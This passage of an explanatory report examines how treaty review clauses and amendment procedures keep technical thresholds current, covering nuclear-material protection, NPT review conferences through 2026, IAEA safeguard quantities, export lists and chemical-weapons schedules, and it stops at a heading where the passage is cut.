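# Review Clauses in Arms-Control and Technology Treaties, and Whether They Keep Technical Thresholds Current

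## What are review clauses and technical thresholds?

Many arms-control and technology treaties contain a number or list that determines what the rules cover, and many also contain a clause for reviewing the text later. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which obliges its parties to guard civilian plutonium and uranium against theft, has both. Annex II, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2019), sorts material into categories by type and mass. Unirradiated plutonium (roughly, plutonium not contained in highly radioactive spent fuel) falls in Category I at 2 kilograms or more, Category II between 500 grams and 2 kilograms, and Category III from 500 grams down to 15 grams. A Category I shipment must travel under constant surveillance by escorts who stay in close contact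 with a response force, but a 1.9-kilogram shipment, which falls in Category II, need not.

Article 16 of the same treaty required a conference of the parties five years after the 2005 amendment took effect, to review whether the treaty, including its annexes, was still adequate "in the light of the then prevailing situation". A majority of the parties can call further conferences, at least five years apart. The first review conference met in Vienna in March 2022, and, according to Energy Jobline (2025), the next will be in April 2027.

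Article 16 is a review clause, a provision that requires or allows the parties to re-examine the treaty at set times. They do this at a meeting called a review conference. The 2-kilogram figure is a technical threshold, a number or list entry that determines whether a rule covers an item or activity. To change such a number formally, states normally need an amendment, which is a change to the treaty text. An amendment usually binds only the states that ratify it, meaning that they confirm their consent after signature or adoption.

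### Danger, proxy and value

The negotiators feared that someone would make a bomb from stolen material. Nobody can measure how close a thief is to a bomb, so the rule uses the mass of plutonium, which anyone with a scale can measure. Mass is the proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the danger the rule addresses. The value is the figure negotiators set for the proxy, here 2 kilograms. Technical or political change can make the value wrong while the proxy stays sound, or it can make the proxy itself unsound.

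An outdated value is a threshold whose measure still works but whose number is now too high or too low. The convention's rule on spent fuel is an example. Fuel that has been in a reactor gives off radiation that endangers anyone who tries to steal it, so a state may place it one category lower, with lighter guarding, while it emits more than 1 gray an hour at one metre (the gray is a unit of absorbed radiation dose). Critics object that a thief willing to die could still carry the fuel away, because only a far higher dose rate would disable him within minutes. Dose rate is still a sensible thing to measure, and raising the number would meet the objection. The parties rewrote the footnote containing this rule in 2005, but they only converted the old figure of 100 rads into newer units. Spent fuel of the less heavily used kind takes roughly 70 to 120 years to decay below the present threshold,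 and a higher one would require heavier guarding sooner.

An outdated measure is a threshold based on a quantity that no longer tracks the danger, so changing the number cannot fix it. British car tax between the world wars is a simple example from outside treaty law. It depended on a rated horsepower, D²n/2.5, where D is the cylinder diameter in inches and n is the number of cylinders. The formula suited early engines, but it left out the piston's stroke length and the engine's speed. Manufacturers therefore built engines with narrow cylinders and long strokes, and the rating became a poorer measure of the cars' actual power. Changing the charge per horsepower would have changed how much money the tax raised, but it would not have made the rating measure power again.

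### How a treaty's number can change

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty about how treaties work, sets default rules for amending a treaty that has no rule of its own. Under Article 39, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement. Under Article 40, every party must receive notice of a proposed amendment and may take part in deciding how to respond and in negotiating any amendment. At an international conference, adopting the text requires the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

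But adopting an amendment does not by itself bind any state. Suppose the parties lowered a 2-kilogram threshold to 1 kilogram under these default rules. A state that accepted the change would have to provide escorts for a 1.5-kilogram shipment. A state that did not accept it would keep the old threshold, which would also govern dealings between the two, since it is the only version they share. A state that joined the treaty afterwards would ordinarily be party to both versions, and would apply the new one with states that had accepted it and the old one with the rest. Article 41 also lets a smaller group of parties change the rule among themselves if the treaty permits it, or if the treaty does not prohibit it and the change leaves the other parties' rights and the treaty's purpose intact.

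Under the nuclear-material convention, a majority of the parties can call an amendment conference. Two thirds of all parties must adopt an amendment, which takes effect for those that have ratified it once two thirds of the parties have done so. According to *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2021), by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which administers the convention, the parties adopted an amendment by consensus on 8 July 2005, and it entered into force almost eleven years later, on 8 May 2016. In December 2019, 37 states still belonged only to the original convention, according to the IAEA's *Report of the Meetings of the Preparatory Committee* (2022). Delegates debated whether those states could attend the coming review conference as full participants or as observers.

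A review conference is much easier to hold, because its conclusions do not by themselves amend the treaty. The experts who prepared the 2022 meeting noted that it would take no legally binding decisions. Most hoped for consensus, but some insisted on a vote if consensus failed. They could not agree on whether adequacy was a yes-or-no question, and they noted that an inadequate treaty might need a remedy other than an amendment. One of the case studies they proposed was the radiation of spent fuel. According to Hiroshima for Peace, Russia and the United States both went on to declare the amended convention adequate, and Russia added that it needed no new amendments. The convention's first review conference, in 1992, had a similar result. According to NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear security, the 35 states present unanimously declared their full support for the treaty. A review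 clause puts the question of adequacy on the agenda but gives states no reason to change their answer.

A conference decision can still have legal effect if the parties use it to agree on what the treaty's existing words mean. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of later agreements between the parties about its meaning. The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019) annexes conclusions on such agreements by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Under these conclusions, a conference decision counts as such an agreement so far as it expresses agreement in substance about interpretation, whatever its form. Parties who agree in this way are presumed to be interpreting the treaty, not amending it. They can therefore broaden the meaning of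 a word such as "weapon" or "toxic", but they probably cannot use reinterpretation to change a numerical limit from 2 kg to 1 kg.

Some treaties put their technical matter in an annex and give the annex a faster route, a simplified change procedure, which needs no fresh ratification by every party. The Chemical Weapons Convention keeps its lists of controlled chemicals in such an annex, and *Article XV* of that convention lays down the steps:

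1. A party proposes a change, and the Director-General, who heads the treaty's secretariat, has 60 days to evaluate it.
2. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, sends all parties a recommendation within 90 days.
3. If the Council recommends adoption and no party objects within another 90 days, the change stands approved.
4. It enters into force for every party 180 days after the Director-General gives notice of the approval.

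If no party objects, the procedure takes about a year. A single objection sends the proposal to the next session of the Conference of all the parties, where two thirds of those voting can approve it if there is no consensus. The Government of Canada has published one such decision, on adding two families of toxic chemicals, which reached the Conference because one party had objected in time. A full amendment of the same convention is far harder because it needs a majority of all parties with no vote against, and then ratification by every state that voted in favour.

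Shipping law goes further in treating silence as consent. Under tacit acceptance, a change takes effect unless enough parties object by a deadline. The safety treaty SOLAS, whose amendment article appears in i-law's *2003 Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*, applies this rule to most of its technical annex. An expanded Maritime Safety Committee adopts a change by a two-thirds majority of the governments voting. The change counts as accepted after two years, or after a shorter period of at least one year set by the committee, and enters into force six months later. Objections block it only if they come from more than a third of the governments, or from governments whose fleets make up half the world's merchant tonnage. If the change takes effect despite objections, the governments that objected are not bound by it, whereas under the chemical convention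 an approved change binds objectors too. The International Maritime Organization's guide *Conventions* explains that tacit acceptance was introduced because none of the amendments to the previous SOLAS treaty between 1966 and 1973 had gathered enough acceptances to take effect. Amendments now generally take 18 to 24 months.

Finally, a treaty can expire on a fixed date. Its technical threshold expires with it, and the states must negotiate a new treaty if they still want a limit.

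| Route | Who decides, and how | Whom the change binds | If the parties do not agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review conference | The parties present, usually by consensus | Nobody, in law | The old number stays |
| Amendment (Vienna default) | Two thirds of states voting at a conference, then each state by ratifying | States that ratify | The old number stays, or two numbers apply side by side |
| Simplified change procedure (chemical lists) | The Council recommends and silence approves; after an objection, the Conference votes | All parties | The old list stays |
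| Tacit acceptance (SOLAS annex) | Two thirds of governments voting, then silence until the deadline | All parties except objectors | The old rule stays |
| Agreed reinterpretation | The parties together, with no set vote | All parties, as a guide to the meaning | The ordinary meaning stands |
| Expiry and renegotiation | The states that negotiate the next treaty | States that join it | The number lapses |

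The last column probably matters most. On almost every route, failed talks leave the old threshold in force, so a government that prefers it only has to wait. Tacit acceptance weakens that government's position because, once a change has won the required vote, doing nothing helps it take effect. When a treaty expires, however, deadlock hurts the states that want a limit and benefits those that would rather have none.

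### Why states accept fixed numbers, and what flexibility costs

States write numbers into treaties because numbers make compliance easier to check. If a treaty sets a 2-kilogram threshold for guarding plutonium, a government can tell in advance whether the rule covers a 1.5-kilogram shipment, and an inspector can check afterwards. If the treaty only required states to guard "dangerous quantities", each state would judge its own conduct, and the others could prove very little.

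The number in a treaty is also the result of a bargain. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962, for example, gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their existing dominance, while many African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted shares that could change. According to the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, the countries could not have agreed on a permanent division, but all of them accepted a temporary one because they could live with their shares for a few years and then bargain again. The parties redrew the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% between the first agreement and the last. Koremenos thinks it quite likely that the United States would have refused to join an agreement without an end date.

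In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) argues that states limit a treaty's duration when they cannot foresee how its gains will shift. In her formal model, they do so more as uncertainty and risk aversion increase, and less as the cost of limiting duration increases. She tested this on a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. One set of coders classified the problem each agreement faced and another classified its design, so that knowledge of one would not bias the coding of the other. She reports strong support for the hypothesis, and 60% of the sample faced high uncertainty of this kind.

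This is good evidence about what negotiators choose, but weaker evidence about what keeps a technical number right. A quota works if the parties still agree to it, whereas a safety threshold can be wrong even when they do. Each renegotiation also takes time and reopens concessions that somebody thought were settled, and Koremenos notes that replacing an agreement generally takes more resources as the number of parties grows. A government that expects a looser limit in five years also has less reason to adapt to the present one. States can loosen a treaty in other ways, and *The Continent of International Law*, also by Koremenos, covers escape clauses, withdrawal clauses, reservations and deliberate imprecision alongside duration. Those devices let a state avoid a threshold without updating it.

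### Training compute, and a test for review clauses

A limit on artificial intelligence can have the same three parts. The danger is what an AI model could do, or help somebody do, and the usual proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measure a total, whereas a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 90 days perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A rule can use such a figure as a reporting trigger, above which developers have certain duties, or as a cap, above which training is forbidden. Such a threshold weakens over time because algorithmic efficiency improves. Developers need less training compute to reach a given level of capability,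 so a fixed number of FLOP comes to permit more capable models.

Whether a review clause has kept a threshold current, for plutonium or for compute, depends on whether the parties revised the number, whether the revision took effect before the old number stopped separating dangerous cases from harmless ones, and whether it served the purpose of the rule. The last criterion is needed because parties can also change a number to reduce an industry's paperwork when the danger has not changed. The parties to the nuclear-material convention have not revised its numbers, since the 2005 amendment kept the kilogram thresholds and changed only the units of the radiation threshold. This is not a failure for plutonium, provided a bomb still takes as much of it as the negotiators assumed. Critics of the radiation threshold would say that leaving it unrevised was a failure.

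## What have the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences changed?

The best-known review clause in arms control is in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Five parties (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) may possess nuclear weapons but must pursue negotiations on disarmament. The others renounce them, accept IAEA inspections and keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. The parties have held eleven review conferences, most recently in April and May 2026, and have never changed the treaty's text. Some conferences produced political commitments, and one extended the treaty's life. They did very little work on technical thresholds because the treaty contains hardly any.

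### Review, amendment and extension

Article VIII(3) required a conference five years after the treaty took effect, to review whether its purposes and provisions "are being realised". A majority of the parties could then call further conferences at five-year intervals. To change the text, the parties must use Article VIII(2):

1. Any party sends a proposed amendment to the depositary governments (the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia, which keep the treaty's official records), and they circulate it.
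2. If a third of the parties ask for a conference, now 64 states, the depositaries convene one.
3. A majority of all parties, now 96, must approve the amendment. That majority must include all five nuclear-weapon states and every other party that sat on the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors on the day the text went out.
4. The amendment enters into force once a majority of the parties, again including every one of those states, has ratified it.

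More than thirty governments can therefore stop an amendment, either when they vote or when they ratify. No amendment conference has ever met.

The parties have preferred review to amendment mainly because it commits governments to less. Their successors can treat a final document as somebody else's political promise. An amendment conference would also give every party a chance to reopen the bargain between the five nuclear-weapon states and the rest. The amendment vetoes alone do not explain the preference, because review conferences work by consensus and any of the 191 parties can in practice block a final document. The rules allow a two-thirds vote once attempts at consensus have failed, but no conference has adopted a final document that way.

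Article X(2) gave the parties one decision with direct legal force. Twenty-five years after the treaty took effect, a majority had to choose whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, and the choice would bind every party without ratification. The non-nuclear states could have settled for a short extension and made the next one depend on disarmament. They gave up that leverage in 1995, when the conference extended the treaty indefinitely. It did so without a vote because a majority clearly favoured this. In return, the conference adopted disarmament principles, a stronger review process and a resolution on the Middle East. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf 2026) describes the resolution as essential to getting the Arab states to agree. Rauf, a former IAEA official who helped draft the new review process on Canada's behalf, is a severe critic of the nuclear-armed states.

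### The record since 1975

| Conference | Consensus document on substance? | What it contained, or what blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | A declaration of support for the treaty and its safeguards |
| 1980 | No | Disarmament, above all a ban on nuclear tests |
| 1985 | Yes | A declaration that recorded the disagreement over a test ban |
| 1990 | No | The test ban again |
| 1995 | In part | Three decisions and a resolution, but no agreed review, because of disarmament |
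| 2000 | Yes | 13 Practical Steps towards disarmament |
| 2005 | No | The agenda, the standing of earlier commitments, Iran and the Middle East |
| 2010 | Yes | A 64-point action plan |
| 2015 | No | A proposed conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | No | References to the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine |
| 2026 | No | A paragraph on Iran |

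The Astana Times' *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York* (2026) lists 1995, 2000 and 2010 as the conferences that produced major political roadmaps. The 1995 principles set a 1996 deadline for finishing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and negotiators met it. But the treaty has still not entered into force, because nine states whose ratification it needs have not ratified it or, in Russia's case, have withdrawn their ratification.

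At the 2000 review conference, the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. One of the 13 steps agreed there was to preserve the 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences, but the United States left that treaty in 2002. The conference did update one part of the NPT without amending it. Article V promised non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s had hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. The parties agreed to interpret the article in light of the test-ban treaty, which forbids such explosions.

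The 2010 plan covered disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The parties also endorsed a 2012 conference on the proposed Middle East zone. That conference never met, and the 2015 review failed because of a dispute over a new attempt to hold one.

### The 2026 conference

The president of the 2026 conference, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, tried to avoid the usual last-minute rush by circulating a 13-page "zero draft" only ten days into the four-week meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). He revised it on 13, 17 and 21 May and issued a last text at midnight as the final day, 22 May, began. Viet spoke of four versions, but Flatoff and Kimball count five in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), presumably because they include the first.

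The text shrank as the talks went on. In *One Day To Go*, Elbahtimy (2026) counted 45 operative paragraphs in the 21 May revision, down from 93 in the previous version. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), by the end Viet had cut references to the urgency of disarmament, to promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and to a successor for New START, the American-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that expired in February 2026. He had also dropped the principle that the indefinite extension of 1995 does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific commitments, despite their quarrels with one another. Most other states managed to keep a passage urging ratification of the test-ban treaty, over American objections.

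#### The Iran paragraph

Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards in June 2025 and again in early 2026, and the IAEA's Board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The zero draft covered both the attacks and the breach. Iran objected to being singled out by name, and the United States objected to a passage expressing concern about the attacks. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* (2026) records that Viet removed the explicit reference to the attacks in his first revision, and that Iran complained about that too.

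By the last draft, the dispute had narrowed to paragraph 15, which expressed serious concern about breaches of safeguards agreements in general and then added that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Viet left the paragraph in square brackets, the usual sign that delegations have not agreed. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran refused to accept it and still wanted the attacks condemned.

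Viet then had to decide whether to put the text forward for adoption. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes doing so as one of a president's strongest ways to apply pressure, because a government that dislikes a widely supported text must then block it openly. Viet chose not to put the text forward, a course that Rauf reports China suggested. He told reporters that he had seen there was no consensus, so nobody had blocked it, and that he wanted to stay neutral. The American delegate nevertheless blamed Iran and said his government had been ready to accept the last text.

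The United States tried once more, proposing that the conference adopt the seven paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported the idea, but Russia and China opposed it. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Iran did too. The paragraphs were already much weaker than in the 21 May revision, which provided for an open session with each nuclear-weapon state on its national report, using questions that other parties had sent in beforehand. In the last text, the sessions were private and applied only to the next review cycle.

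So a third conference in a row ended without an agreed document, which had never happened before. Commentators disagree about how far Iran was the cause. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) describes paragraph 15 as the justification people quickly gave for the failure. Chatham House calls the Iran conflict the primary cause but thinks another dispute might have had the same effect. Russia, for example, wanted a passage on North Korea's weapons removed, and South Korea wanted it kept. The Iran dispute was clearly enough to prevent agreement, but because Viet never put the text to the conference, nobody knows whether those states would have accepted it without paragraph 15.

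#### What happened to the language on AI

Artificial intelligence came up because governments fear that automated systems could influence a decision to launch nuclear weapons. In the zero draft, Viet proposed that states maintain effective human control over these weapons at all times. Many delegations supported this, and several said the draft did too little about AI in nuclear command and communications. The 17 May version still included human control and measures to reduce the risks of AI. On 21 May, Viet replaced both with a single reference to "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" in a list of topics for voluntary talks.

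Rauf writes that Russia alone had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts, but the others seem to have had doubts as well. Elbahtimy's *10 Issues to Watch in the 2026 Review Conference* notes that France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all opposed a recent UN resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. Before the conference, Schiff and Ashtakala (2026) had argued in *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* for bringing such subjects into the review. Viet raised the subject, as a review clause allows, but because the conference worked by consensus, the states whose weapons were at issue could remove it.

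### Proposals for reform

Before the conference ended, the Netherlands and 30 other states proposed changes to the review process, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the 21 May plenary. They wanted to hold the next conference in 2030, with two preparatory meetings instead of three, the second at least six months before the conference. They also wanted strict time limits, a rolling agenda, a standing bureau of chairs and regular use of early drafts. Rauf objects that the plan would have tacitly changed the 1995 decision on preparatory meetings and left less time to question the nuclear-weapon states about disarmament. The proposal found too little support, and the parties scheduled the next conference for 2031, with preparatory meetings in 2028, 2029 and 2030.

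Other suggestions since the conference concern what reviews should cover. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each of the last three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and argues that reviews should not focus on such issues even if they cannot ignore them. Chatham House agrees that a consensus meeting is the wrong place to judge an active crisis. It recommends that the five nuclear-weapon states resume their own talks on reducing risk, and that the non-nuclear states coordinate pressure on those five between conferences. As a precedent, it cites the 1985 conference, where Washington and Moscow cooperated to get an agreed document even though arsenals were near their Cold War peak and Israel had bombed a safeguarded Iraqi reactor.

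Taking regional disputes off the agenda would be difficult, since a party accused of breaking the treaty is an obvious subject for a review of how the treaty is working. Better scheduling would not have reconciled the United States and Iran either. NTI's *Risky Business* instead recommends measures against accidental or unauthorised use, which nuclear-armed states can adopt without anyone else's consent.

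### Does the treaty need a final document?

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded reporters after the 2026 conference that the treaty's legal obligations remain in force. The IAEA continues its inspections under its agreements with each state, which do not depend on a conference document. Russia's delegate said the conference had fulfilled its mandate because the parties had reviewed how the treaty was working.

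The history of membership partly supports this view. South Africa, China and France joined in the two years after the failed conference of 1990. North Korea, the only state to announce its withdrawal, did so in 2003, even though the most recent conference had succeeded. Chatham House considers the treaty's record on non-proliferation impressive by historical standards, because far fewer states have nuclear weapons than analysts in the 1960s feared.

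Elbahtimy rejects this reasoning as "self-soothing". He argues that a treaty gets its strength from its parties' continued acceptance and investment, and that three failures show they no longer agree on what the treaty is for. There is some evidence for this too. In 2017, two years after the first of these failures, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which now has 99 parties. These states remain in the NPT, but many no longer rely on its reviews to produce disarmament. *Out of the Ashes* (2026), an article in Arms Control Today, describes the review process as the best mechanism for dealing with problems such as nuclear build-ups, but one that is becoming irrelevant.

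Both views can be right because they concern different goals. The treaty has kept its members and its inspections even when review conferences produced no final document. The conferences have been much less successful at securing disarmament, and even those that reached agreement mostly produced promises that the nuclear-weapon states later dropped or reinterpreted. By 2031 the parties will have gone 21 years without agreeing on a final document.

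### Where the numbers are

None of this shows whether review conferences can keep a technical threshold current, because the NPT contains almost no such thresholds to revise. Its one fixed parameter is a date. Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualifies because it first tested in 1964, but India, which first tested in 1974, does not. Technical progress can make a mass limit obsolete, but not this date, which exists to close the list of nuclear-weapon states. A later cut-off would reward states that built weapons after the treaty was written, so the parties have good reason not to change the date.

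The numbers that inspectors and customs officers use are in other documents, which governments or officials can change without amending the treaty.

#### The IAEA's significant quantities

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement with non-nuclear states aims to promptly detect any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but it does not define that amount. The IAEA's secretariat supplies the figures, on the advice of a standing group of experts. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. The values have not changed since the 1970s, and there is no required schedule for revising them.

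In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the IAEA should cut its significant quantities to about an eighth. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium and exploded with a force of about 20 kilotons. Cochran and Paine estimated that a state with high technical skill could get the same yield from 3 kilograms. They estimated that a 1-kiloton bomb, which would still devastate a city centre, would need 3 kilograms of plutonium if built by a state with little skill and 1 kilogram if built by a highly skilled one, or 8 and 2.5 kilograms respectively of highly enriched uranium.

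The IAEA defends its threshold by citing the definition of a significant quantity, which is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The definition allows for material lost in conversion and manufacture. The IAEA uses the figure to plan inspections and does not present it as the least that a bomb could contain. This defence is fair for a beginner's bomb. If the device needs 6 kilograms of plutonium, a threshold of 8 allows for the loss of a quarter of the material. But if a skilled state needs only 3, the same threshold makes sense only if that state would lose more than 60%. The US Department of Energy has declassified the statement that 4 kilograms is hypothetically enough for one device.

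The statistics of measurement also provide a practical case for the higher figure. Suppose inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing a loss and will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. If their measurement errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the smallest loss they can detect at those odds is about 3.3σ. Detecting a loss of 8 kilograms requires a σ of no more than about 2.4 kilograms, and detecting a loss of 1 kilogram requires about 0.3. A large plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel might process 8,000 kilograms a year. With an error of 1%, σ on the annual balance is 80 kilograms, and the smallest detectable loss is about 264 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities.

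At such a plant, inspectors already have to rely on cameras, seals and more frequent accounting. A threshold of 1 kilogram would make their goal harder to meet without improving their instruments, and it would subject many smaller stocks to closer inspection. These practical problems are reasons to hesitate, but they do not show that 8 kilograms is the right estimate of the danger. Judging by the published figures, it looks outdated for technically advanced states. If Cochran and Paine are right about the most skilled designers, even the 2-kilogram threshold at which the convention on protecting nuclear material requires the heaviest guarding is too high.

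The 20% line between low and high enrichment has drawn similar criticism. Developers of some new reactors want fuel enriched to just below it, known as high-assay low-enriched uranium. The IAEA sets a significant quantity at 75 kilograms of uranium-235 below the line and 25 kilograms at or above it. That is about 380 kilograms of uranium at 19.75% enrichment, compared with 125 kilograms at 20%. Rauf complains that the IAEA reserves its strictest safeguards for material above the line, against expert advice and despite recent research suggesting that the new fuel could serve as a starting material for a weapon.

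#### The suppliers' export lists

Article III(2) forbids parties to sell non-nuclear states equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or processing the material used in weapons, unless IAEA safeguards apply. The treaty does not list this equipment. A group of supplier governments, the Zangger Committee, began meeting in 1971 to work out what the phrase covered, and published its first list in 1974. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's nuclear test that year, issued guidelines in 1978. In 1992 it added a second list, of goods with both civilian and nuclear uses, after inspectors discovered how much Iraq's secret weapons programme relied on such goods.

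These lists contain many technical thresholds. For example, the second list controls maraging steel, a very strong alloy suitable for the rotors of uranium centrifuges, if it has a tensile strength of 1,950 megapascals or more. Specialists from member governments propose changes, the Nuclear Suppliers Group considers them at its yearly plenary, and members then put the new list into their own export laws. A general review between 2010 and 2013 led to 54 changes. The Zangger Committee usually adjusts its list to match.

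The suppliers can revise their guidelines quickly, but the guidelines have less authority than a treaty. They are voluntary, they cover only the members' exports, and many importing countries resent rules they had no part in writing. An easy procedure also does not guarantee revision. The IAEA could change its significant quantities without any treaty procedure, yet it has left them alone for about half a century, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group regularly revises its lists even though it decides by consensus, as the NPT conferences do. The difference probably depends on who bears the burden of a change. Suppliers want their competitors to face the same controls on new equipment, while a lower significant quantity would mean more inspections for the inspected states and a larger bill for the governments that fund the IAEA.

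## How have the chemical and biological weapons conventions kept up with science?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a long list of technical thresholds and a simplified procedure for changing them, both of which the Non-Proliferation Treaty lacks. Its parties have changed the list of chemicals once, in 2019, after someone used an unlisted nerve agent in an English city. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, obliges its parties to consider new science when they review it, but it contains no list or number for them to update. Both treaties define the forbidden weapon by its purpose, so they cover weapons that nobody had thought of when diplomats wrote the texts. This has kept the prohibitions current, but it gives inspectors much less help in deciding where to look.

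### A ban by purpose, and lists for inspectors

Article II of the chemical convention, which Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs reproduces, defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, regardless of where it came from or how it was made. A toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

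Chlorine is on none of the convention's lists, and water companies legally buy it by the tonne, but it is a chemical weapon when used in a bomb. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, found that somebody had used chlorine as a weapon in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, according to CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a set of daily reports for a network of non-governmental groups. Syria and Russia reject the finding because they dispute the evidence, not because chlorine is unlisted.

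Inspectors cannot judge intentions at every chemical plant, so the convention also has three schedules of chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 covers substances, such as sarin, that have few uses except as weapons. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial use, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. The negotiators chose the entries by toxicity, history of use in war and commercial utility, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a page by India's national authority for the convention (NACWC). The schedules do not define what a chemical weapon is, according to a note at their head that appears in OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

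The main thresholds are annual quantities. The Schedule 2 figures come from the treaty annex in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, and the inspection figures for Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals come from NACWC's *Thresholds*.

| Chemicals | Example | Declaration required above | Inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, ricin | Any production, except under 100 grams in a research or medical laboratory | Every declared facility |
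| Schedule 2A, marked with an asterisk | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kilogram | 10 kilograms |
| Schedule 2A, others | Amiton, a former pesticide | 100 kilograms | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

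A Schedule 2 plant site is covered if it exceeded the relevant threshold in any of the previous three years or expects to exceed it in the next. A site that processes 60 kilograms of amiton a year need not declare it, one that processes 300 kilograms must, and one that processes 1.2 tonnes must declare it and may be inspected. For Schedule 1 chemicals, each state may also hold no more than 1 tonne in total for permitted purposes.

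The parties have not changed any of these quantities since negotiators finished the text in 1992. The quantities still make sense against the danger the negotiators had in mind, an army building a stockpile, but thresholds based on mass are useless against an assassin who needs only a few grams. The nerve agent that killed a woman in the English town of Amesbury in 2018 came in a perfume bottle, and no inspectorate could enforce a threshold low enough to catch so small an amount.

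### Reviews, and the faster route beside them

Article VIII(22) of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the parties to meet in special session about every five years to review the convention, taking scientific and technological developments into account. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, made up of 25 independent experts, writes a report before each review. The conferences of 2003, 2008 and 2013 agreed on final documents. The 2018 conference did not, mainly because earlier that year a majority had voted, against the objections of Russia, Syria and others, to let the OPCW identify who had used chemical weapons. The 2023 conference also failed to agree on a final document. None of the five conferences changed the convention's schedules of chemicals.

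Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can propose a change to its schedules, the lists of chemicals it controls, at any time under *Article XV*, so updates need not wait for a review conference. Every change to the schedules must go through the article's simplified procedure, however political the dispute. Changes to the other annexes can use that procedure only if they are administrative or technical, and the rules on challenge inspections (short-notice visits that one state demands of another) cannot be changed this way.

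An unopposed change takes only about a year because the first two deadlines overlap, with the Director-General evaluating a proposal while the 41-member Executive Council is already considering what to recommend. If no state party objects, the Council's recommendation stands, even if it is to reject the change. An objection sends the matter to the Conference.

Only a government can start the procedure. Neither the Director-General nor the scientists can, however sure they are that an entry is missing.

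### The Novichok amendment

#### What people knew before 2018

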